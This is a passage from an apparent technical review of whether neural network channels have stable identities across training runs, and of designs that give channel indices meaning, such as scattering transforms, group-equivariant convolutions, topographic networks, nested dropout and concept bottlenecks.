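Linear mode connectivity means that the barrier is close to zero. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that independently trained networks usually meet this condition once their channels are in a suitable order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) supported the conjecture with several matching methods. One of them reorders the channels one layer at a time to bring the two networks' weights as close together as possible, and cycles through the layers until the order stops changing. The barrier shrank as the networks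 became wider. A wider layer has more candidates to match each channel, so a close match is more likely.

However, a low barrier does not prove that the channels match. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, describe earlier experiments in which extremely wide networks could be averaged without any reordering. The fully connected network had 8192 units per hidden layer, and VGG-11 had 16 times its usual number of channels. At these widths, each network's weights hardly respond to the other's activations, so both computations can run side by side in the averaged network. When the two networks are averaged equally, the activations in layer $\ell$ are $2^{-\ell}$ times the sum of the originals, so the class scores of a five-layer network shrink to 1/32 of the sum. This makes the network less confident without changing which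 class scores highest, and rescaling the scores restores a low loss.

Ito and colleagues look for an order of the channels that reduces this interference, which is nearly the opposite of looking for channels that match. Averaging then works at smaller widths than it does without reordering. Adding the weights of reordered networks even combined a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, a case where matching by weights works poorly. Merging can therefore succeed either because the channels correspond or because they interfere little with each other.

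Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study when a feature settles on the same neuron in every training run, a property they call neuron identifiability. One way to encourage it is to fix some weights at random values that all runs share, so that the neurons are no longer interchangeable. This can fail when the inputs are strongly related. If pixel 2 always has a tenth of pixel 1's brightness, a neuron that can't use pixel 1 can compute the same function as one that can, but it needs a weight ten times as large on pixel 2. Training that favours small weights may then give the feature to the neuron that can use pixel 1 every time. Where this happens, two networks can be averaged without first matching their neurons. Ordinary convolutional layers have no such built-in differences between channels.

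Even closely matched units may affect the output differently. The entries of learned dictionaries vary between training runs, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that only 12% to 70% of matched pairs had a matching effect on the output, depending on the model and layer.

### Channels as random samples

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard, Rochette and Mallat, 2023) proposes a model in which a channel in one network need not have a counterpart in another. It treats the filters of a trained layer as independent random samples from a distribution. Training determines the distribution, and the random initialization determines which samples a particular network gets. Since the next layer's filters act on channels that differ between networks, the model first rotates each network's activations into a common frame.

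This explains how two networks can be similar as wholes and different in their parts. For a layer with $d$ filters $w_k$ and two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the average product of activations approaches a fixed value as $d$ grows:

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho(w_k\cdot x)\,\rho(w_k\cdot x')\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E_w\big[\rho(w\cdot x)\,\rho(w\cdot x')\big]$$

The random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, so it is a quarter as large with 1024 channels as with 64. Two wide networks can therefore have nearly identical similarity tables, and a CKA close to 1, even if they share no filters. Guth and colleagues report that trained image classifiers approximately follow the model, and networks with newly sampled filters can perform about as well as the trained ones.

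The model may also explain the decline in matching that Li and colleagues measured. If filters vary along $D$ independent properties, the typical gap between a filter and its nearest neighbour in a sample of $n$ is roughly $n^{-1/D}$ of the range. With 256 channels, the gap is about 1/256 of the range for one property, a quarter for four and half for eight. Edge detectors differ in a few properties, such as orientation and size, so two networks will have close pairs by chance. Deeper channels can differ in many more ways, so close pairs are less likely. The model doesn't explain the partial recovery in layer 5, which may occur because both networks must produce the same classes soon afterwards.

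Sampling also explains why groups differ in size, such as the four green channels in one network and three in the other. If a type of channel makes up 1% of the distribution, a layer of 256 channels contains 2.6 of them on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. In a layer of 96 channels, that chance is 38%. Some features would then be missing from a network because they are rare.

The near-perfect pairs are harder to explain with the simplest version of the model, which uses a Gaussian distribution. In a space with many dimensions, two samples from a smooth distribution almost never coincide. Nearly identical channels in different networks therefore suggest that the distribution has sharp peaks at channel types that most training runs produce. The general model allows such peaks, but they give some channels an identity across networks that samples from a smooth distribution would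 lack.

The assumption of independence looks doubtful too. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond in turn as an image rotates. If their angles were drawn independently at random, the largest gap between neighbours would average about 105 degrees, compared with 36 for even spacing. A second detector at the same angle would add little to what the network can recognise, so training would tend to spread them out.

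In their 2026 counts of shared neurons, Dravid and colleagues found that the share of units with a close counterpart shrinks as networks get larger. This is a further difficulty for the idea that larger networks just draw more samples from one fixed distribution, because they would then cover it more densely and the share should grow. Their test is not clean, though, since it counts mutual best matches between different kinds of transformer, and the larger models also have more layers and may learn features that the smaller ones lack.

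## Can a network be built so that its channel index has a meaning?

Naming, splitting and matching channels are all attempts to recover meanings that nobody assigned from a trained network. Some researchers instead build the network so that a channel's number has a meaning. Depending on the design, the number can indicate an address, a known transformation of the image, a place in a learned order, a neighbourhood, a rank or a name.

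### A path as an address

In a scattering transform, anyone can read what a channel computes from its label, before the network has processed a single image. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, build it from wavelets that they choose in advance. It is a network of the simpler kind that Mallat later described, in which each new channel comes from just one earlier channel. A channel two wavelets deep has the activations

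$$x(u,p)=\big|\,|x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\psi_{j_2,\theta_2}\big|\star\phi_J(u)$$

where $\star$ stands for convolution and $\psi_{j,\theta}$ is a wavelet of width about $2^j$ pixels, turned to the angle $\theta$. The vertical bars keep the size of each number and drop its sign (or its phase, for complex wavelets), and $\phi_J$ averages over a window about $2^J$ pixels wide.

The channel's label is its path, $p=((j_1,\theta_1),(j_2,\theta_2))$. For example, the channel with path ((1, 0°), (3, 90°)) first picks out fine detail in one orientation, then measures how the strength of this detail varies in the perpendicular direction over about eight pixels.

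With six angles and three scales, there are 18 paths with one wavelet and 324 with two. Taking absolute values moves most of the variation to coarser scales, so the network needs only the paths whose second wavelet is coarser than the first, which leaves 108. The second wavelet adds information. Bruna and Mallat compared two textures with the same power spectrum, meaning the same amount of variation at each scale and orientation. Relative to the variation within one of the textures, the distance between them was 1 with one wavelet, which is too small to tell them apart, and 5 with two.

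The parts of a path behave like coordinates. Rotating a texture by 30 degrees adds 30 degrees to every angle in the path, and doubling its size moves every scale by one step. Neighbouring paths tend to have related activations. Bruna and Mallat use this to compress the output with a cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. They apply it along the scales and angles, and on natural images the slowest third of the waves contains more than 99% of the energy (the sum of squares). Such a transform would be meaningless along the channel index of an ordinary layer, because the order of the channels is arbitrary.

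*Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) applies wavelets along the angle index as well as along positions, so that a classifier can learn how much to ignore rotation.

The drawback is that the filters can't adapt to the task. Jacobsen and colleagues noted in 2017 that classifiers using predefined or unsupervised representations barely exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while trained convolutional networks exceeded 90%. The path also describes only the sequence of operations that produced an activation, not whether a feather or a fence caused it.

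### Four rotations and a cyclic index

Group-equivariant networks learn their filters but use each one in several orientations. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) replaces the single channel index with a pair $(k,r)$, where $k$ identifies the learned filter and $r=0,1,2,3$ is the number of quarter turns applied to it.

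A 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1 in the top row and −1, −1 in the bottom row responds to patches that are brighter at the top. Turning it anticlockwise in quarter turns gives three more filters, which respond to patches that are brighter on the left, at the bottom and on the right. The table shows the four filters' activations after ReLU for a patch with 5, 3 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row, and for the same patch after each successive quarter turn in the same direction.

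| Patch (top row; bottom row) | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3; 1, 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0; 5, 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1; 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 5; 0, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each quarter turn of the patch moves the activations one place along $r$, with the last place wrapping around to the first. When a whole image is given a quarter turn, each of the four maps also turns by 90 degrees.

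The next layer has to preserve this pattern. At a single position, with one filter and a 1 × 1 window, it computes

$$y(r)=\rho\Big(\sum_{s}x(s)\,w(s-r)\Big)$$

where $s-r$ wraps round after 3. If $w(0)=1$, $w(1)=2$ and the other weights are zero, the activations 7, 3, 0, 0 become 13, 3, 0, 14. The rotated patch's activations, 0, 7, 3, 0, become 14, 13, 3, 0, which is the same list moved one place. The weight depends on the difference between two channel numbers, just as an ordinary filter's weight depends on the difference between two positions. With wider windows, the filter turns in space as its weights shift along $r$.

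Taking the largest value over $r$ gives 7 for all four versions of the patch, so the output no longer depends on the rotation. Cohen and Welling tested when to take this maximum, using randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the digits. Taking the maximum after every layer reduced this to 3.21%, and taking it only after the last convolutional layer reduced it to 2.28%. Information about how the parts of a digit are rotated relative to one another evidently helps the later layers.

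Adding mirror images to the rotations gives eight versions of each filter. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes the channels of such layers as coming in groups of four or eight. Cohen and Welling report that using all eight versions in a 44-layer residual network reduced its error on CIFAR-10 from 9.45% to 6.46%, with about 2.6 million parameters in both cases. With extra training images made by flipping and shifting, the error fell from 5.61% to 4.94%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures. It reports higher errors for both networks, but the equivariant network still did better than the ordinary one, with 8.06% against 13.10% without the extra images and 5.78% against 7.66% with them.

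A network can need more computation without having more parameters. In the digit experiment, Cohen and Welling replaced 20 ordinary channels per layer with 10 filters, each applied in four orientations. Each filter has weights for 10 × 4 input channels at every offset, so the layer still has 400 weights per offset. But it computes 40 output channels from 40 input channels, which takes 1600 multiplications per offset and position instead of 400.

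The rotation index is meaningful only within one filter. Training could just as well have learned the filter in a different orientation, and its four channels would then have the same contents but start at a different rotation. So $r=0$ may mean "brighter at the top" for one filter and "brighter on the left" for another. The order of the filters is still arbitrary, so $k$ is as meaningless as before. Ten filters have $10!\times4^{10}$, or about $3.8\times10^{12}$, equivalent numberings, far fewer than the $40!$, or about $8\times10^{47}$, of an ordinary layer with 40 channels.

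InceptionV1 was not designed to relate its channels this way, but it learned a family of curve detectors that are approximately rotated copies of one another, with scattered channel numbers. Group-equivariant networks make the copies exact and put them in order, but only for transformations that the designer can list in advance. Cohen and Welling point out that listing every member of a large group may not be feasible. For some changes, such as from one style of chair to another, nobody has a list of the transformations.

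### Learned attributes with an order

Jacobsen and colleagues try to order the channels without deciding beforehand what the order should represent. Their hierarchical network follows a mathematical proposal by Mallat, who gives musical pitch as an example of a possible ordered attribute. If a layer's filters are sorted by frequency, raising the pitch of a note moves its activations along the channel index, at least approximately. The network should learn such attributes from the training images.

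The network replaces the single channel index with a vector, $v=(v_1,\dots,v_j)$, which gains one entry per layer. Each new layer is a convolution over positions and over the existing attributes:

$$x_j(u,v,v_j)=\rho\Big(\sum_{u',v'}x_{j-1}(u-u',v-v')\,w_{v_j}(u',v')\Big)$$

On the right, $v$ stands for the attributes of the earlier layer, $(v_1,\dots,v_{j-1})$. The new attribute $v_j$ identifies the filter the network used. The 16 filters of a layer are learned without constraint, so filter 5 need not resemble filter 6. But the next layer slides its filters along $v_j$ as if it were a spatial direction, so training benefits from putting related filters next to each other. Shuffling the values of $v_j$ would generally change what the network can compute, for the same reason that shuffling pixels does.

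Convolution along an attribute means that a shift along it in one layer produces a shift in the next. Summing over the attribute then removes the effect of the shift. If the activations along $v_1$ are 0, 4, 1, 0 and a shift changes them to 0, 0, 4, 1, the sum is 5 both times. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the final class scores don't change when the activations of an inner layer shift along its attributes. (This holds exactly if the activations that leave one end return at the other, and otherwise only if nothing is lost at the ends.)

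Adding a dimension in every layer would soon make the array too large to store, so the network keeps only the last three attributes. With the two spatial indices, every layer from the third onwards is a five-dimensional array, $x_j(u_1,u_2,v_{j-2},v_{j-1},v_j)$. A new attribute has 16 values, which subsampling reduces to 8 in the next layer and 4 in the one after. The network then sums over that attribute. A typical layer therefore has 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 channels.

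Each filter in the version for CIFAR-10 covers 3 × 3 positions and 7 × 11 steps along two attributes, so it has 693 weights, and a layer with 16 filters has 11,088. An ordinary 3 × 3 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has about 2.4 million weights, because it shares weights across positions but not across channels.

The table compares the network with two ordinary convolutional networks of the time. The second version of the hierarchical network has an extra non-linearity inside each layer.

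| Network | Parameters, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Parameters, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.098 million | 91.43% | 0.25 million | 62.01% |
| Hierarchical, second version | 0.34 million | 92.50% | 0.89 million | 63.19% |
| All-CNN | 1.3 million | 92.75% | 1.3 million | 66.29% |
| Network in Network | 0.98 million | 91.20% | 0.98 million | 64.32% |

On CIFAR-10, the first version has about a thirteenth of All-CNN's parameters, and its accuracy is 1.3 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it has about a fifth of the parameters, and its accuracy is 4.3 points lower.

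The smallest figure, 0.098 million, leaves out some of the weights adjusted in training. Jacobsen and colleagues build each filter as a sum of products, each with one factor for positions and one for attributes, and merge the factors only after training. Nine products could represent any filter of this size, but accuracy improved with 16 and again with 32. With 32 products, a layer has 39,712 adjustable weights instead of 11,088. The second version can't merge its factors, so its total of 0.34 million includes them all. Counted this way, the hierarchical network is no smaller than ResNet-20, an ordinary residual network that reached 91.25% accuracy with 0.27 million parameters. The results still show that a network can share weights along its channel index and classify small images about as well as its contemporaries.

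### What changes when an attribute shifts?

If an attribute has a meaning, moving along it should change something recognisable. Jacobsen and colleagues can't just shift the activations and display the corresponding image, because usually no such image exists. Suppose $v_1$ is the angle of a filter. Rotating a photograph moves the activations along $v_1$ but also rotates every map. Shifting the activations along $v_1$ alone leaves the maps unrotated, and no photograph produces that combination.

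They therefore search for the nearest real image. For a chosen photograph, they take the activations at the central position and sum over the oldest attribute, which leaves a table indexed by $v_{j-1}$ and $v_j$. They shift this table by $\tau$ steps along $v_{j-1}$ and find the training image whose own table is closest to the shifted one. Repeating this for $\tau=1,2,3,\ldots$ gives a row of photographs that should show what the attribute $v_{j-1}$ changes.

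In the deep layers, the photographs mostly belonged to the same class as the original. One row that began with a bird contained a car, but the car's table was quite different from the shifted one. In the early layers, the photographs came from different classes and differed in many ways at once. Jacobsen and colleagues believe that the early attributes correspond to fine, low-level properties, but concede that these "can not be identified just by looking at these images". The search fixes one table of numbers, and everything else about the photograph can vary. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest changing known properties of many images and measuring how the tables respond, but leave this for future work.

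The result for the deep layers is weaker evidence than it seems. The class scores don't change when activations shift along an earlier attribute, so a photograph that closely matches the shifted table will tend to have the same class as the original. The architecture makes this likely whatever the attribute represents. Even if every photograph in a row shows a bird, readers may not be able to tell from the row whether the attribute is pose, background or something people have no word for.

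Jacobsen and colleagues write that the indices "could be interpreted as addresses in organized arrays". The order of the channels in their network is not arbitrary, because the convolutions depend on it. But nobody knows what changes between index values 5 and 6, so the order alone does not give the index a meaning.

### Neighbours on a sheet

In the visual cortex, nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. Topographic networks imitate this by giving each channel a place on a two-dimensional sheet and encouraging neighbouring channels to be alike. For instance, a layer with 64 channels can form an 8 × 8 sheet, so each channel's index gives its row and column.

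Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, do this with an extra term in the training loss. All the weights of one channel's filter form a list, and the first entries of all the lists, laid out on the sheet, form a small picture. So do the second entries, and so on. If $C_i$ is the $i$-th of these $N$ pictures and $C_i'$ is a blurred copy of it, the term is

$$\mathcal L_{topo}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{C_i\cdot C_i'}{\|C_i\|\,\|C_i'\|}$$

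Each fraction is the cosine similarity between a picture and its blurred copy, which is high if neighbouring channels have similar weights. In a one-dimensional example, four channels have the weights 3, 1, 3, 1. Blurring them by averaging pairs gives 2, 2, 2, 2, with a similarity of 0.89. In the order 3, 3, 1, 1, the blur changes nothing and the similarity is 1. Networks with these two orders can compute the same function, so only the extra term distinguishes them. Permutation symmetry therefore still holds, and the finished network works without the sheet.

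In a trained ResNet-18, regions of the sheet responded selectively to faces, bodies or scenes. The maps for faces and bodies were similar (0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those for faces and scenes were opposed (−0.41). Deb and colleagues report the same pattern in the brain. A researcher who finds one face channel in such a network knows to look for others nearby, whereas in an ordinary layer a channel's position gives no clue to where the others are.

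Stronger smoothing lowers accuracy. When the extra term was applied in the same eight places as in TDANN, an earlier topographic network, TopoNet's accuracy fell 3% compared with its own baseline, against 6% for TDANN. At the strongest setting, the drop was 25%. A ResNet-50 with weak smoothing performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, a much smaller network. In small networks the drop can be slight, and *Beyond topography* (2025) found that spatial constraints had little effect on how accuracy developed during training.

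Neighbouring channels could be similar and still each respond to a mix of unrelated things. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested this on a vision transformer with a simpler penalty, the squared difference between the weights of adjacent units. They scored how unevenly each unit's activation is spread over 100 classes, where a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

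The penalty did affect groups of units. Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units most active for a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into the network as it processed another image. This changed the class scores 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units did in the network without the penalty, and 2.79 times as much in the network with it. They call these groups clusters, but the units were only 6% closer together on the sheet than in the ordinary network, where they were scattered almost at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few units gained influence over each class than that this influence gathered in one place.

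Two other designs change what the sheet covers. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) drops the convolutional rule that every position uses the same filters. Its networks develop smooth maps of orientation in the first layer and areas for particular categories in the last. A unit's place on the sheet depends on both its region of the image and the pattern it responds to most strongly, so the distinction between $u$ and $k$ partly disappears. According to Deb and colleagues, nobody had scaled this architecture to ImageNet when they did their work.

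*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) puts units from an image encoder, an audio encoder and a language module on one sheet. Unlike ordinary channel numbers, each unit's fixed pair of coordinates belongs to a system shared by all layers. Researchers still have to measure what each region responds to in order to interpret the coordinates.

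### Channels in order of importance

A channel index can also work as a rank. During training, nested dropout picks a random cut-off $b$ at each step and sets all channels after the first $b$ to zero. Channel 1 is always available and the last channel rarely is, so the network performs best when the most useful information is in the earliest channels.

Suppose three channels store three independent attributes with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the network has to reconstruct all three. In ordinary training every channel is available, so the error is zero in any order. Now suppose the network keeps only the channels up to a random cut-off, which is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The order 9, 4, 1 then gives errors of 5, 1 and 0, or 2 on average, while the reverse order gives 13, 9 and 0, or about 7.3 on average. Minimizing the average error under a random cut-off therefore favours the first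 order.

Matryoshka representations use a few fixed cut-offs instead of a random one. A network might have to classify each image from the first 8 numbers of its representation, then the first 16, the first 32 and so on, and training adds up the errors. A user can then keep only the beginning of the representation to save memory. As in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, only the groups between cut-offs are ranked, not the numbers within each group.

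A channel's rank measures how much the network would lose without it, but doesn't show what the channel detects. The most useful channel may well be a mixed one, since a channel that helps with many classes is more useful than one that responds only to wheels. The ranking also depends on the training task. The same attributes could rank in opposite orders in a network trained to recognise birds and one trained to recognise places.

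### Channels with a name

The most direct way to give a channel a meaning is to assign one before training. In a concept bottleneck, one layer has a unit for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and the rest of the network sees only these units. People label the training images with the concepts as well as the class. If $\hat c_i$ is the value of unit $i$, $c_i$ is its label, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $y$ is the true one, training reduces

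$$\ell(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_i\ell(\hat c_i,c_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the concepts. A user can read the concept values behind a prediction, correct a wrong one by hand and see how the prediction changes.

Concept whitening needs fewer labels, because it uses a set of example images for each concept and requires no concept labels for the main training images. It first transforms a layer's activations so that the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating the activations keeps both properties, so the method can choose a rotation that maximizes channel 1's activation on photographs of wheels, channel 2's on photographs of faces, and so on. If a layer has 256 channels and the researcher supplies ten concepts, the other 246 channels have no assigned concept.

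A unit named for one concept can also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose that gulls and crows both have the label 1 for "wings", and that the trained unit gives 0.99 for gulls and 0.90 for crows. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is correct for every bird. But the next layer can separate the two species with a threshold of 0.95, and a user would wrongly conclude that the network recognised a gull by the presence of wings.

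Training encourages such differences whenever the listed concepts are not enough to determine the class. The differences reduce the class term of the loss and barely increase the concept term, because 0.90 is close to 1. Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 prevents leakage by this route, but it also removes the difference between a confident answer and a doubtful one, and it makes the class harder to predict if the list is incomplete. A longer list makes leakage less useful for predicting the class but requires more labelling.

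### Accuracy, labels and what remains unnamed

The designs differ in how much a person has to supply and in what the channel number still leaves open.

| What the index gives | What people have to supply | What remains unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| An address | all the filters | the objects that cause an activation |
| A known transformation | a list of transformations | the pattern that each filter detects |
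| A learned order | the number of values per attribute | every attribute |
| A neighbourhood | the shape of the sheet | every region, until someone tests it |
| A rank | the cut-offs | what each channel responds to |
| A name | labels or examples for each concept | leaked information and anything not on the list |

Only the last design attaches words to channels, and it is the only one that needs concept labels or examples. The others constrain how channels relate to one another, and a network can learn those relations from its ordinary training task.

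The effects on accuracy are hard to compare because the experiments used different networks and images. Rotated filters reduced errors even on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright, but they required more computation. Learned attributes lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points compared with All-CNN, and topographic smoothing reduced performance by anywhere from almost nothing to a quarter of the baseline's. Fixed wavelets scored more than ten points below trained networks on CIFAR-10. A constraint on the channels seems to help when it matches a regularity in the images, as rotation does for edges and textures. The sheet of a topographic network matches no such regularity in the photographs, and the same weights have to both keep the sheet smooth and classify the images.
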